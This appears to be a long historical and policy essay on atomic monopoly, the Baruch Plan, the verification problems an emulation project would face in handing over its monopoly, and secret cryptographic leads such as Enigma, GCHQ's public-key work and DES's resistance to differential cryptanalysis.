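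American officers had similar ideas. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that support for preventive war was widespread among air leaders after 1945, but that they were often cryptic in advocating it because attacking first offended a strong American ideal. In October 1945 a board under General Carl Spaatz advised that the air force should prepare for "preventive or retaliatory action". Groves wrote more bluntly in a memorandum of early 1946 that a realistic United States would not allow any country not firmly allied with it to have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. In 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests suggested that the country should reconsider its tradition of waiting for an aggressor to strike.

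These arguments depend on four quantities: the harm *A* from a preventive war, the harm *B* from a later war in which both sides have bombs, the chance *p* of that later war if nobody acts, and the chance *q* that the preventive war ends the danger for good. The expected harm from waiting is *pB*. The expected harm from attacking is *A* plus (1 − *q*)*pB* for the danger that remains. Attacking therefore does less expected harm only if *A* is less than *qpB*.

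Von Neumann put *p*, the probability of a later war, close to 1, while Russell thought *B*, the harm it would do, was enormous. Neither paid as much attention to *q*, the probability that a preventive war would avert the later one, and the Harmon report suggests that it was low. The United States did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, did not expect bombing to bring surrender, and had no army large enough to occupy the country. If *q* and *p* were both one half, a preventive war would be justified only if the later war would do more than four times as much harm. This calculation counts only harm, so it would not persuade anyone who thought that starting such a war was wrong in itself.

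During the monopoly, the government hardly answered these arguments directly. In November 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, set out aims towards the Soviet Union that it hoped to achieve by methods short of war. The policy paper NSC-68 gave a fuller answer in April 1950. It argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would leave the Soviet army able to dominate most of Europe and Asia.

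The dispute became public that summer, during the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in August that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned it. A few days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if ordered. Truman then said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and not of free democratic countries.

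### Why the United States held back

Historians have not agreed on why the United States used its atomic monopoly as it did. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain American leaders' choices about nuclear weapons. These choices are hard to explain partly because the government often didn't make a clear one. In May 1948 the Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a policy on atomic warfare. State Department officials replied that the question had never formally come before them, and it was still not obvious that the president alone would decide whether to use the bomb (*NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, The President and the Bomb). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) likewise finds that policy in these years came more from muddling through than from grand strategy.

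In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester treats the failure to exploit the bomb as a puzzle, since a state that cared only about power should have tried to keep its monopoly. Writers have offered several explanations. The United States may have lacked the means, as Rosenberg's figures suggest, or feared that the Soviet army would take Western Europe in response. Truman may have thought attacking the Soviet Union immoral or known that voters would not support it. American leaders may also have seen no need to hurry.

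The political scientist Nina Tannenwald sets out the moral explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that a general taboo developed only gradually after 1945, when most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima, and that it did so partly because Truman came to regard the bomb as different from other weapons. In his article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), Marc Trachtenberg finds that officials took preventive war much more seriously than earlier historians had realised, but mainly after the Soviet test, when they could see the American advantage shrinking.

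How well these explanations work depends on the year.

Public opinion and the lack of any reason to attack are enough to explain why the United States did not use its monopoly against the Soviet Union in 1945. The Soviet Union had been an ally until the summer, and Americans wanted their soldiers home. The Army shrank by more than a million people in October and by more than a million again in November. The small size of the stockpile mattered less, because Truman did not know exactly how many bombs there were and had other doubts about using them. When his budget director, Harold Smith, remarked that October that the president had an atomic bomb up his sleeve, Truman replied that he wasn't sure it could ever be used.

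The best explanation for why the United States did not rush in 1946 is the belief that its lead would last. Groves expected it to last up to 20 years, and the government was offering to put atomic energy under international control. Public opinion was also still against a rush. In January, soldiers demonstrated from Manila to Frankfurt because the Army was sending them home too slowly. With about nine bombs, the United States couldn't have defeated the Soviet Union, but this may not have been why Truman held back. According to the diary of his press aide Eben Ayers, Truman guessed in October that the country had only about half a dozen bombs, and thought that was enough to win a war.

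**For 1947**, the strongest explanation for why the United States did not exploit its atomic monopoly is that it lacked the means. Truman knew by then that he had no bomb ready to use, and the armed forces had neither a joint war plan nor enough trained assembly teams. The United States had little usable advantage to give up, so this was hardly restraint. It responded to Soviet power that year mainly with economic aid to Europe.

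**In 1948** Soviet strength in Europe and Truman's own aversion to using the bomb both discouraged an attack. The stockpile grew from about 30 bombs to about 110, which made an attack possible, though only 30 aircraft could have carried it out. Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions. Later research suggested that only about a third were at full strength, but American planners believed they could not hold the continent. If the United States had bombed Soviet cities over the Berlin blockade, it would probably have lost Western Europe.

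Truman's behaviour that year is also the best evidence for the moral explanation. In July, a month into the blockade, he refused the armed forces' request to transfer the bombs to them from the Atomic Energy Commission. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recorded him saying that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September, however, Truman told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to use it, but would do so if necessary. That month the National Security Council told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and left the decision to the president. Truman seems to have ruled out starting an atomic war, but kept the option of using the bomb if the Soviet Union started a war.

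**In 1949**, a lack of capability no longer explains much of American restraint by itself. With up to 200 bombs, the United States could have killed millions of people, and the Soviet Union could not have hit back at American cities. But Harmon and his colleagues had concluded that an atomic attack would neither win the war nor save Western Europe, so Soviet conventional strength is the best-supported explanation. The CIA also still thought a Soviet bomb was probably years away, which reinforced American restraint by making it easy to put off any hard decision.

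American officials lost their confidence in a long lead in September 1949, when they learned of the Soviet test. By the following summer the United States had about 300 bombs, the Soviet Union had only a handful, and American troops were fighting in Korea. Preventive war had more supporters in Washington than before, but Truman still rejected it, which suggests that confidence in a long lead had not been the only reason for American restraint.

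## The Baruch Plan and the attempt to give the monopoly up

In 1946, while the armed forces worked out how to use a handful of bombs, American diplomats offered to hand the whole atomic programme to an international body. The offer is the closest precedent for a sole emulation project giving up its monopoly. It failed within a year, and historians still disagree about whether either side meant it to succeed.

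### Where the offer came from

Zaidi and Dafoe trace the idea to 1944, before the bomb was built, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks before an arms race began. Bohr did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. Later that year, Bush and Conant proposed free exchange of scientific information and inspection by an international organisation. In November 1945 Bush added a series of stages, ending with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses.

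Secretary of State Byrnes adopted a version of Bush's plan once he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In January 1946, with Soviet support, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed something to propose to it. Byrnes appointed his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was the only nuclear physicist among them.

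After about seven weeks' work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They accepted from the start that the American monopoly could not last, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

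The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, which was to ban bombs, let countries build their own reactors and send inspectors to check them.

Their first objection to relying on inspectors was technical. A country that wants atomic power and a country that wants bombs do much of the same work, from mining uranium to running reactors. An inspector would therefore have to discover what the owners of a lawful plant meant to do with its product. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to follow the movements of individual scientists as well as check the accounts. Technology would also keep changing, and inspectors could not look for kinds of plant they did not know existed.

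The consultants thought the human problems would be worse. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for cheating, so the job would attract the sort of people who had joined prohibition squads. Foreigners questioning citizens and opening company files would cause resentment everywhere, including in the United States. Every visit would imply that the host government might be lying. A government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat first.

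Later experience suggests the consultants were too pessimistic about this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets its members run their own reactors under international inspection. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb, but most countries that could build bombs have not done so. But the treaty had an easier task than the 1946 plan, because it let five countries keep the bombs they already had.

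### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. It alone could study atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it with a new method.

Inspection would be much simpler if only the authority could mine uranium. Any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner said the uranium was for. Inspectors would have to find forbidden activity, which is easier than finding a forbidden purpose behind lawful activity. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that could start a chain reaction, and on its having few commercial uses at the time.

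Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually generating power with "denatured" fuel. This was uranium or plutonium mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Zaidi and Dafoe say denaturing is technically impossible. This is broadly right for plutonium, but uranium-235 diluted with ordinary uranium cannot be used in a bomb until somebody enriches it again.

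The authority would have no army able to defend its plants against a host country. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could do the same. Any seizure would be a public warning of war, and no country would begin with a large advantage. The system relied for its safety on the time between that warning and the first new bomb.

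### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but made the terms harder in his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946).

Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He also wanted to stop any country from using its veto to protect itself from punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any action against itself. Baruch argued there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

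According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. They suggest he made his changes to protect business, to reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed, and to show that he was more than a messenger for somebody else's report.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. This departed less from the Acheson-Lilienthal report than the plan's other changes did, since the report had already left bomb-making secrets until the final stage. Acheson's committee had also stressed that the report did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

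Listeners received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably not worth fighting over, because the only real punishment for a great power that built bombs would have been war, which no voting rule could prevent or guarantee.

### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One United Nations committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would work on compliance, both under the Security Council. Gromyko insisted on keeping the Council's veto "in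 any circumstances", as the Press reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946).

The Soviet position later softened slightly. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, though he still thought the United States greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. In October one of his scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of checking.

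The historian David Holloway describes what followed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables between Stalin and Molotov. In November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, so the concession did not settle the argument over the veto. Molotov had meanwhile publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might one day answer atomic bombs with their own.

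At the end of December, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it was in the Commission, and the Soviet Union could still veto the report when it reached the Council. The Council sent the question back for more work in March 1947.

The talks continued after any real chance of agreement had gone. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the United States Congress, records a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed them to continue, and they did not suspend the talks until November 1949, when the Soviet Union already had its bomb.

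### The bargaining problem

Barnard and colleagues saw that the American monopoly had two parts, knowledge and physical facilities, and that the United States could give them up at different speeds. The table combines their order of steps with Baruch's terms.

| Stage | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up | Position if the plan collapsed at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
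| Talks | some secret theory | nothing | American monopoly intact |
| Survey and control of ore | ownership of its uranium and thorium | ownership of its ore, and secrecy about where it was | monopoly intact, with the locations of Soviet mines known |
| Transfer of plants | national control of Oak Ridge and Hanford | the right to build such plants itself | United States still has bombs and most of the plants |
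| Disposal of weapons | its bombs, bomb factories and design secrets | any remaining hope of its own bomb | nobody has bombs, but only Americans have built them |

The first American concession, the theory to be disclosed during the talks, was worth much less to the Soviet Union than Washington thought. Acheson's committee estimated that it might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year programme, but Soviet spies had already delivered far more, including details of the implosion bomb.

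The second stage would have required a major sacrifice from the Soviet Union. A survey of its uranium would have sent foreign geologists to the mines that supplied the atomic plants American planners could not find. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its bombs and gained a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave after the early stages having lost very little. They attribute the veto to Baruch, but the consultants had also wanted control of raw materials to come first, because they thought the authority could not do its job without it.

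Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it left the United States, rather than the Soviet Union, with the risk of being cheated. The United States would have destroyed its weapons within three months, before anyone had shown that inspection worked, while the Soviet Union could have continued its own programme in secret.

The timing of disarmament also made agreement harder. Suppose the United States would give up its last bomb *s* years after the treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union would have its own bomb in *t* years if it refused to sign. Refusing would mean *t* more years of American monopoly, after which both countries would have bombs. Signing would mean *s* more years, after which neither would. If *s* was longer than *t*, signing would have prolonged the Soviet Union's period of weakness.

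Baruch gave no dates, but the consultants expected the plan to take years to come fully into operation. In August 1945 Soviet scientists had thought they needed two and a half years to build a bomb, so by June 1946 they would have expected one in about 20 months. This forecast was too optimistic, but it was the one Soviet leaders had when they made their decision. The bomb actually took a little over three years from June 1946, which was still short enough to make waiting attractive.

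A short lead also meant that the United States would lose less by going through with the offer, only *t* − *s* years of monopoly. But it made the offer less valuable to the other side for the same reason. Officials who expected the monopoly to last 20 years, as Groves did, had little reason to offer to give up something so valuable. Those who expected it to last four years had good reason to make the offer, but a well-informed counterpart would not concede much in return.

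The United States could have improved the terms by stopping bomb production when the ore survey began. By the official figures, a year's halt from mid-1946 would have meant about four fewer bombs. The State Department's draft plan of December 1945 had allowed a looser timetable, in which work on one stage could begin before the previous stage was complete. Either a production halt or the looser timetable would have made the early stages less one-sided, though neither would have given Stalin much reason to stop work on a bomb he expected to have soon.

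American officials also had a reason for caution. OSTI's *International Control*, a Department of Energy history, explains that the United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls because it saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat while its own army was shrinking. In return for its bombs, it would have wanted protection from the Soviet army, which the plan did not cover. Baruch hinted at this when he said that a country giving up a winning weapon would need a guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps against war itself.

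### Bikini and the Atomic Energy Act

Meanwhile the United States was still testing bombs and guarding its secrets. On 1 July 1946, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded a bomb above a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another underwater there. The armed forces had planned the tests before the talks began. They wanted to find out what atomic weapons would do to ships, and they invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the first test had destroyed belief in American talk of atomic disarmament.

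On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian commission. Supporters of civilian control had argued that a military programme would make foreigners doubt that the United States wanted international control. Under the act, an international agreement approved by the Senate or Congress would override any conflicting part of the law.

But the act also banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. Wu thinks this may have made other governments doubt that the United States would give up its monopoly.

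The act first hurt Britain, which had begun its bomb programme before the United States did and had then sent its scientists to join the American one. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that full cooperation would continue after the war, but few members of Congress knew this when they voted on the act, which ended most of the cooperation that remained. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. The act therefore pushed a close ally into becoming a third nuclear power, and it can't have encouraged the Soviet Union to rely on American promises to share.

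### Did either side mean it?

Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed their plan could work, and many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned for it. Several of the politicians and officials above them had other motives. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not accept any agreement that eliminated American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

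Zaidi and Dafoe mention the view of some historians that Baruch deliberately wrote a plan the Soviet Union would reject, so that the Soviets would take the blame. They themselves date the loss of hope to mid-1946, and think the administration negotiated only for propaganda after that. But a government that honestly feared cheating might well have insisted, as Baruch did, on firm penalties and on keeping its weapons until the end. The best reading is probably that the United States would have honoured the plan if the Soviet Union had accepted every condition, and that few people in Washington expected the Soviets to do so.

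Stalin's intentions are less in doubt. He had ordered a full-scale bomb programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from the bomb, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan helped them do so. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

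Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, which would mean that better drafting could not have saved it. The American and Soviet governments wanted different things all over the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the time Baruch spoke, the dispute over Iran and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring had made relations worse.

On the other hand, the United States might have succeeded if it had tried earlier. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin in 1944, when the Soviet Union was an ally and its bomb programme was still tiny. But Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb, so he would have learned little from the offer except that Roosevelt was willing to make it. That might have reduced his distrust, or convinced him that the bomb was important enough to speed up his own programme. A modest agreement, such as inspection of declared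 plants without international ownership, might also have been possible in 1947, when the Soviet Union made proposals of that kind, but it would not have ended either country's bomb programme.

One of the less gloomy lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the period is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. They attribute the Acheson-Lilienthal report's success within the government to fear of atomic war, the recent experience of a terrible conventional war, enthusiasm for new international institutions and the prestige of the scientists. They also find that such a policy may need support from people who care mainly about national power, as Byrnes's change of mind shows, though this support can disappear quickly. They warn that one episode can't show how often such efforts fail,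 and that they know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

They wrote with AI in mind, but list many ways it differs from the bomb: private companies develop it, its economic uses are already widespread, and outsiders can't verify what its developers are doing as easily as they can detect a nuclear test. Others use the plan more directly as a model. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group formed in 2024, has been trying since 2025 to persuade the American and Chinese presidents to lead a treaty on the most dangerous AI systems.

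### What an emulation project would have to hand over

To follow the 1946 plan, a government with the only working emulations would have to transfer its equipment and knowledge to an international authority and prove to other governments that it had kept nothing important. The quantities in the table come from the estimates for 2026 hardware in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

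| Asset | What would change hands | What inspectors could check | What they could not easily rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | about 16,000 microscopes for a one-year human scan, and the laboratories that prepare tissue | number, location and output | slow scanning spread over many ordinary laboratories |
| Neuron equations | the files, and the methods for fitting them to a brain | whether they work | copies elsewhere |
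| Stored minds | about 2 petabytes of data for each person | whether each file runs and behaves like that person | other copies, or people scanned in secret |
| Computers | about 20,000 leading AI chips for each running emulation | the size and power use of data centres | what the chips are running, unless inspectors can look inside |

The scanners would be the easiest part of the project to put under international control. Like uranium plants, they are large, expensive and slow to replace, and an international authority could own all the sites able to scan a human brain quickly. Countries could keep smaller laboratories under licence for medical research and animal brains, as they would have kept research reactors under the 1946 plan. Control of scanners would limit how many new people anyone could emulate, but it would not affect people the project had already scanned.

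Computers would be harder to control than uranium. An unauthorised uranium mine would have been suspicious in itself, but a data centre is not, because companies build them for AI and other purposes. One emulation needs 20,000 chips, only about 0.13 per cent of the world's stock of 15 million. An authority could own every large data centre, but then it would also control most of the AI industry. Otherwise it would need permanent access to the machines and a way to recognise an emulation among other programs, which would bring back the kind of inspection that Barnard and colleagues rejected.

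Stored minds and neuron equations would be the hardest things for inspectors to account for, because a project could hand over a file and keep a copy. Inspectors could not rule this out from delivery records. A country that hands over a tonne of uranium has a tonne less, and inspectors can compare the amount of ore mined with the amount of metal produced to look for a shortfall. At 30 terabytes to a hard drive, one stored mind would fit on about 67 drives, which a person could take away in a car. The neuron equations would be much smaller and even easier to hide. Inspectors might find a hidden copy by luck or through an informer, but they could never prove that there wasn't one.

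A treaty that required a project to delete its stored emulations might also require killing, because an emulation, unlike uranium, might be a person. Transferring an emulation to foreign owners would raise a similar objection unless it agreed to go.

Cheating would also take effect much faster. Baruch thought a government that seized a plutonium plant might need a year to make a bomb, giving other countries time to respond. A project with a hidden mind on 67 drives could read them all in parallel in about a day and a half, at a typical 250 megabytes a second per drive. If it also had the equations and enough chips, it could restart its monopoly within days. Spreading the authority's data centres among several countries would not restore a year's warning, since every host could act just as quickly.

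Disclosure by stages would also be riskier for an emulation project. Acheson's committee thought its first disclosures might shorten a rival's five-year effort by one year. Sharing the neuron equations might roughly halve the time a rival needed. The project would therefore want to share the equations last. Other governments would want to see them first, because without the equations they could not judge how an emulation worked or what to look for.

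The authority could encrypt every stored mind so that it would run only on approved computers, and divide the key among several governments so that none could use it alone. This would protect files created inside the system, but it would not guard against an unencrypted copy the project had made earlier. Shulman's joint teams of copied inspectors could also miss such a copy, since they could watch known sites but could not search for a file whose location nobody had revealed.

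A transfer would therefore have the best chance before the first emulation worked. An authority that owned the fast scanners and held the only complete scans could control the first stored minds from the moment they existed. But at that stage the project would have no monopoly to offer in return for other countries' cooperation, and its own government might doubt that there was anything worth controlling.

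## Secret leads in cryptography

The Baruch Plan was a negotiation over a monopoly that everyone knew about. Governments have also kept important leads secret, especially in cryptography, the design and breaking of ciphers. A government can't bargain with a secret lead or use it as a threat, but it also has no rival racing to catch up.

### Britain and the Enigma machine

Enigma was a cipher machine that the German armed forces used until 1945. It replaced each letter with another by passing a current through rotating wheels, whose starting positions changed daily. Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring in late 1932 and read German army messages for most of the next six years. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, they showed British and French codebreakers how they had done it. Britain had broken off contact with French codebreakers in 1919. RUSI's *Poland’s Decisive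 Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK’s SIGINT Operations* explains that it took the threat of war, a cipher that looked unbreakable and a French invitation to persuade the British to cooperate again.

By the summer of 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German air force messages almost every day. This intelligence, later called Ultra, was useful only while Germany trusted its Enigma cipher machines, so the British restricted who saw it and how they could use it. Special units carried the messages to a few senior officers and destroyed them afterwards. An officer who knew of a target only from Ultra could not attack it until he could plausibly have found it another way. In the Mediterranean, the RAF would send an aircraft over a supply convoy whose position Bletchley already knew, so that the Germans would see the aircraft and think it had found the convoy for the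 attack that followed.

German naval officers suspected a leak several times, but investigators kept concluding that Enigma was safe. In February 1942 the navy nevertheless gave its Atlantic U-boats a version with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages for about ten months. A rival can therefore end a secret lead with a routine improvement, without knowing that the lead exists.

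Britain told the United States about its progress from early 1941, before America joined the war, and agreements in 1942 and 1943 led to close cooperation. It never told the Soviet Union. British officials passed some conclusions to Moscow but disguised them as reports from other sources, partly because they knew Germany was reading Soviet messages and might learn the secret from them. Moscow found out anyway. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, smuggled out decrypts before the battle of Kursk.

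About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley near the end of the war, and nearly all of them kept quiet for about 30 years. The secrecy was useful because other countries went on using machines with rotating wheels, and the same methods might work against them. Some Enigma messages were probably still worth reading in the 1950s. *The Last Days of the Enigma* (Kvetkas, 2025) connects the last run of an American bombe, a machine that searched for Enigma settings, with the Berlin tunnel, which the West used to tap East German cables until 1956.

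The secret that the Allies could read German ciphers came out in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former RAF intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. According to *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, it was the first book in English to disclose this, and Winterbotham relied on his memory alone.

### Two popular stories about Enigma

Winterbotham also started the story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to protect Ultra. On the night of 14 November 1940, more than 500 German bombers attacked the city. The raid killed 507 civilians and seriously injured 420, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Winterbotham claimed that a decrypt had named Coventry at three o'clock that afternoon and that he had telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) traces the story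 to Winterbotham's book and two others, by Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

Decrypts from 12 November revealed that Germany was planning an unusually large raid, but British analysts could not identify the target and thought it was probably London or the south-east. Churchill was leaving for the country on the afternoon of the 14th but turned back because he expected the attack on London. At about three o'clock, the RAF found that the radio beams guiding the German bombers crossed over Coventry. Winterbotham may have been remembering this discovery. The RAF then flew more than 100 fighter sorties and bombed German airfields, which it would hardly have done if Churchill had decided to let the raid succeed. Its attempt to jam the beams failed because the jammers used the wrong frequency.

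The evidence does not support the claim that Britain sacrificed Coventry to protect Ultra, although it did sometimes leave a target alone for that reason. Sir Arthur Bonsall, who worked in the section that handled German air force messages, rejects the story in Bletchley Park's *The Coventry Myth* (2015). The story has persisted, and the historian Chris Smith discussed it again in an Anglotopia (2025) interview marking the raid's 85th anniversary.

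ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports that nobody has found evidence for the other story, repeated in several books, that after the war Britain sold captured Enigmas to poorer countries so that it could read their messages. About 30 machines ended up in Israel, and an American collector owns one from Argentina, but this shows only that some Enigmas reached other countries. The story is believable mainly because the United States and West Germany later did something very similar with another company's machines.

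### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, held its best-known scientific lead without making much use of it.

With a traditional cipher, the sender and recipient need the same secret key, which someone must first deliver safely. If each pair in a group of 1,000 people wants its own key, the group needs 499,500 keys. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each person two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

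The best-known version, RSA, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Suppose the recipient secretly chooses the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 along with an exponent, which here also happens to be 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper would need the two primes to work out the private number. They are easy to find from 33, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

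James Ellis of GCHQ had the general idea of public-key encryption in 1969. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, he got it from a 1940s paper by Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, which described how the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper heard only noise. Ellis realised that a recipient could take part in the encryption. In January 1970 he showed that such a system was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a mathematical function to make it work. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, a special case of RSA that used the published product as the power. Two months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

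Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method like Williamson's in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA in 1977. None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ did not disclose until December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died. Matt Blaze circulated a link to Ellis's account in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) and called it the most interesting paper he had seen for some time.

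Almost all the evidence for GCHQ's claim to priority comes from GCHQ itself, which put six papers from 1970 to 1987 online. But Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts the claim, although he had the most to lose from it.

GCHQ's staff did not see how valuable the invention was. Public-key cryptography is most useful for distributing keys, but the armed forces already had couriers and a central authority to do that, so they needed it less than companies or private citizens did. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that the British did not think of it as a way to manage keys, and that digital signatures didn't occur to them. A digital signature uses the same mathematics in reverse, so that the private key marks a message and anyone with the public key can check who sent it.

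The method also faced technical objections. The calculations were slow on 1970s computers, and in December 1977 Ellis wrote that many people feared an impostor could substitute a false public key, which might make the method unusable. Digital signatures later helped solve this problem. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, because very few people could look for solutions or suggest uses. GCHQ gained almost nothing from being first, while outsiders turned the same idea into the basis of online banking and shopping.

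### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

American experts used their secret knowledge better. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM developed a cipher, with advice on the design from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's codebreaking agency. The government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published all of it, but not the reasons for its design.

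DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes. Each S-box takes in six bits, the ones and zeros of computer data, and returns four. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking such ciphers by encrypting two messages with a known difference between them. DES combines bits by the operation ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. For messages *a* and *b* and key *k*,

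(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The unknown key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into an S-box. The difference coming out is less certain, but some values are more likely than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread over all 16 output differences would give 2 pairs each. With enough pairs, an attacker can follow the most likely differences through the cipher and work out parts of the key.

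In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) used the method to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could break versions of up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key, but not the full 16-round cipher. Their later attack on the full cipher was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the victim's machine.

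This resistance was deliberate. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the design team, confirmed that IBM knew about the attack by 1974. The team had chosen S-boxes in which no output difference was too likely, and connected them so that any pattern of differences had to pass through many of them. If each S-box produces the expected difference at most a quarter of the time, a pattern that involves *n* of them has a probability of at most about (1/4)^*n* of getting through. The design ensured that any pattern involved an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes a round. Over 12 rounds that is about 19 S-boxes, which gives the pattern a chance of less than one in 270 billion.

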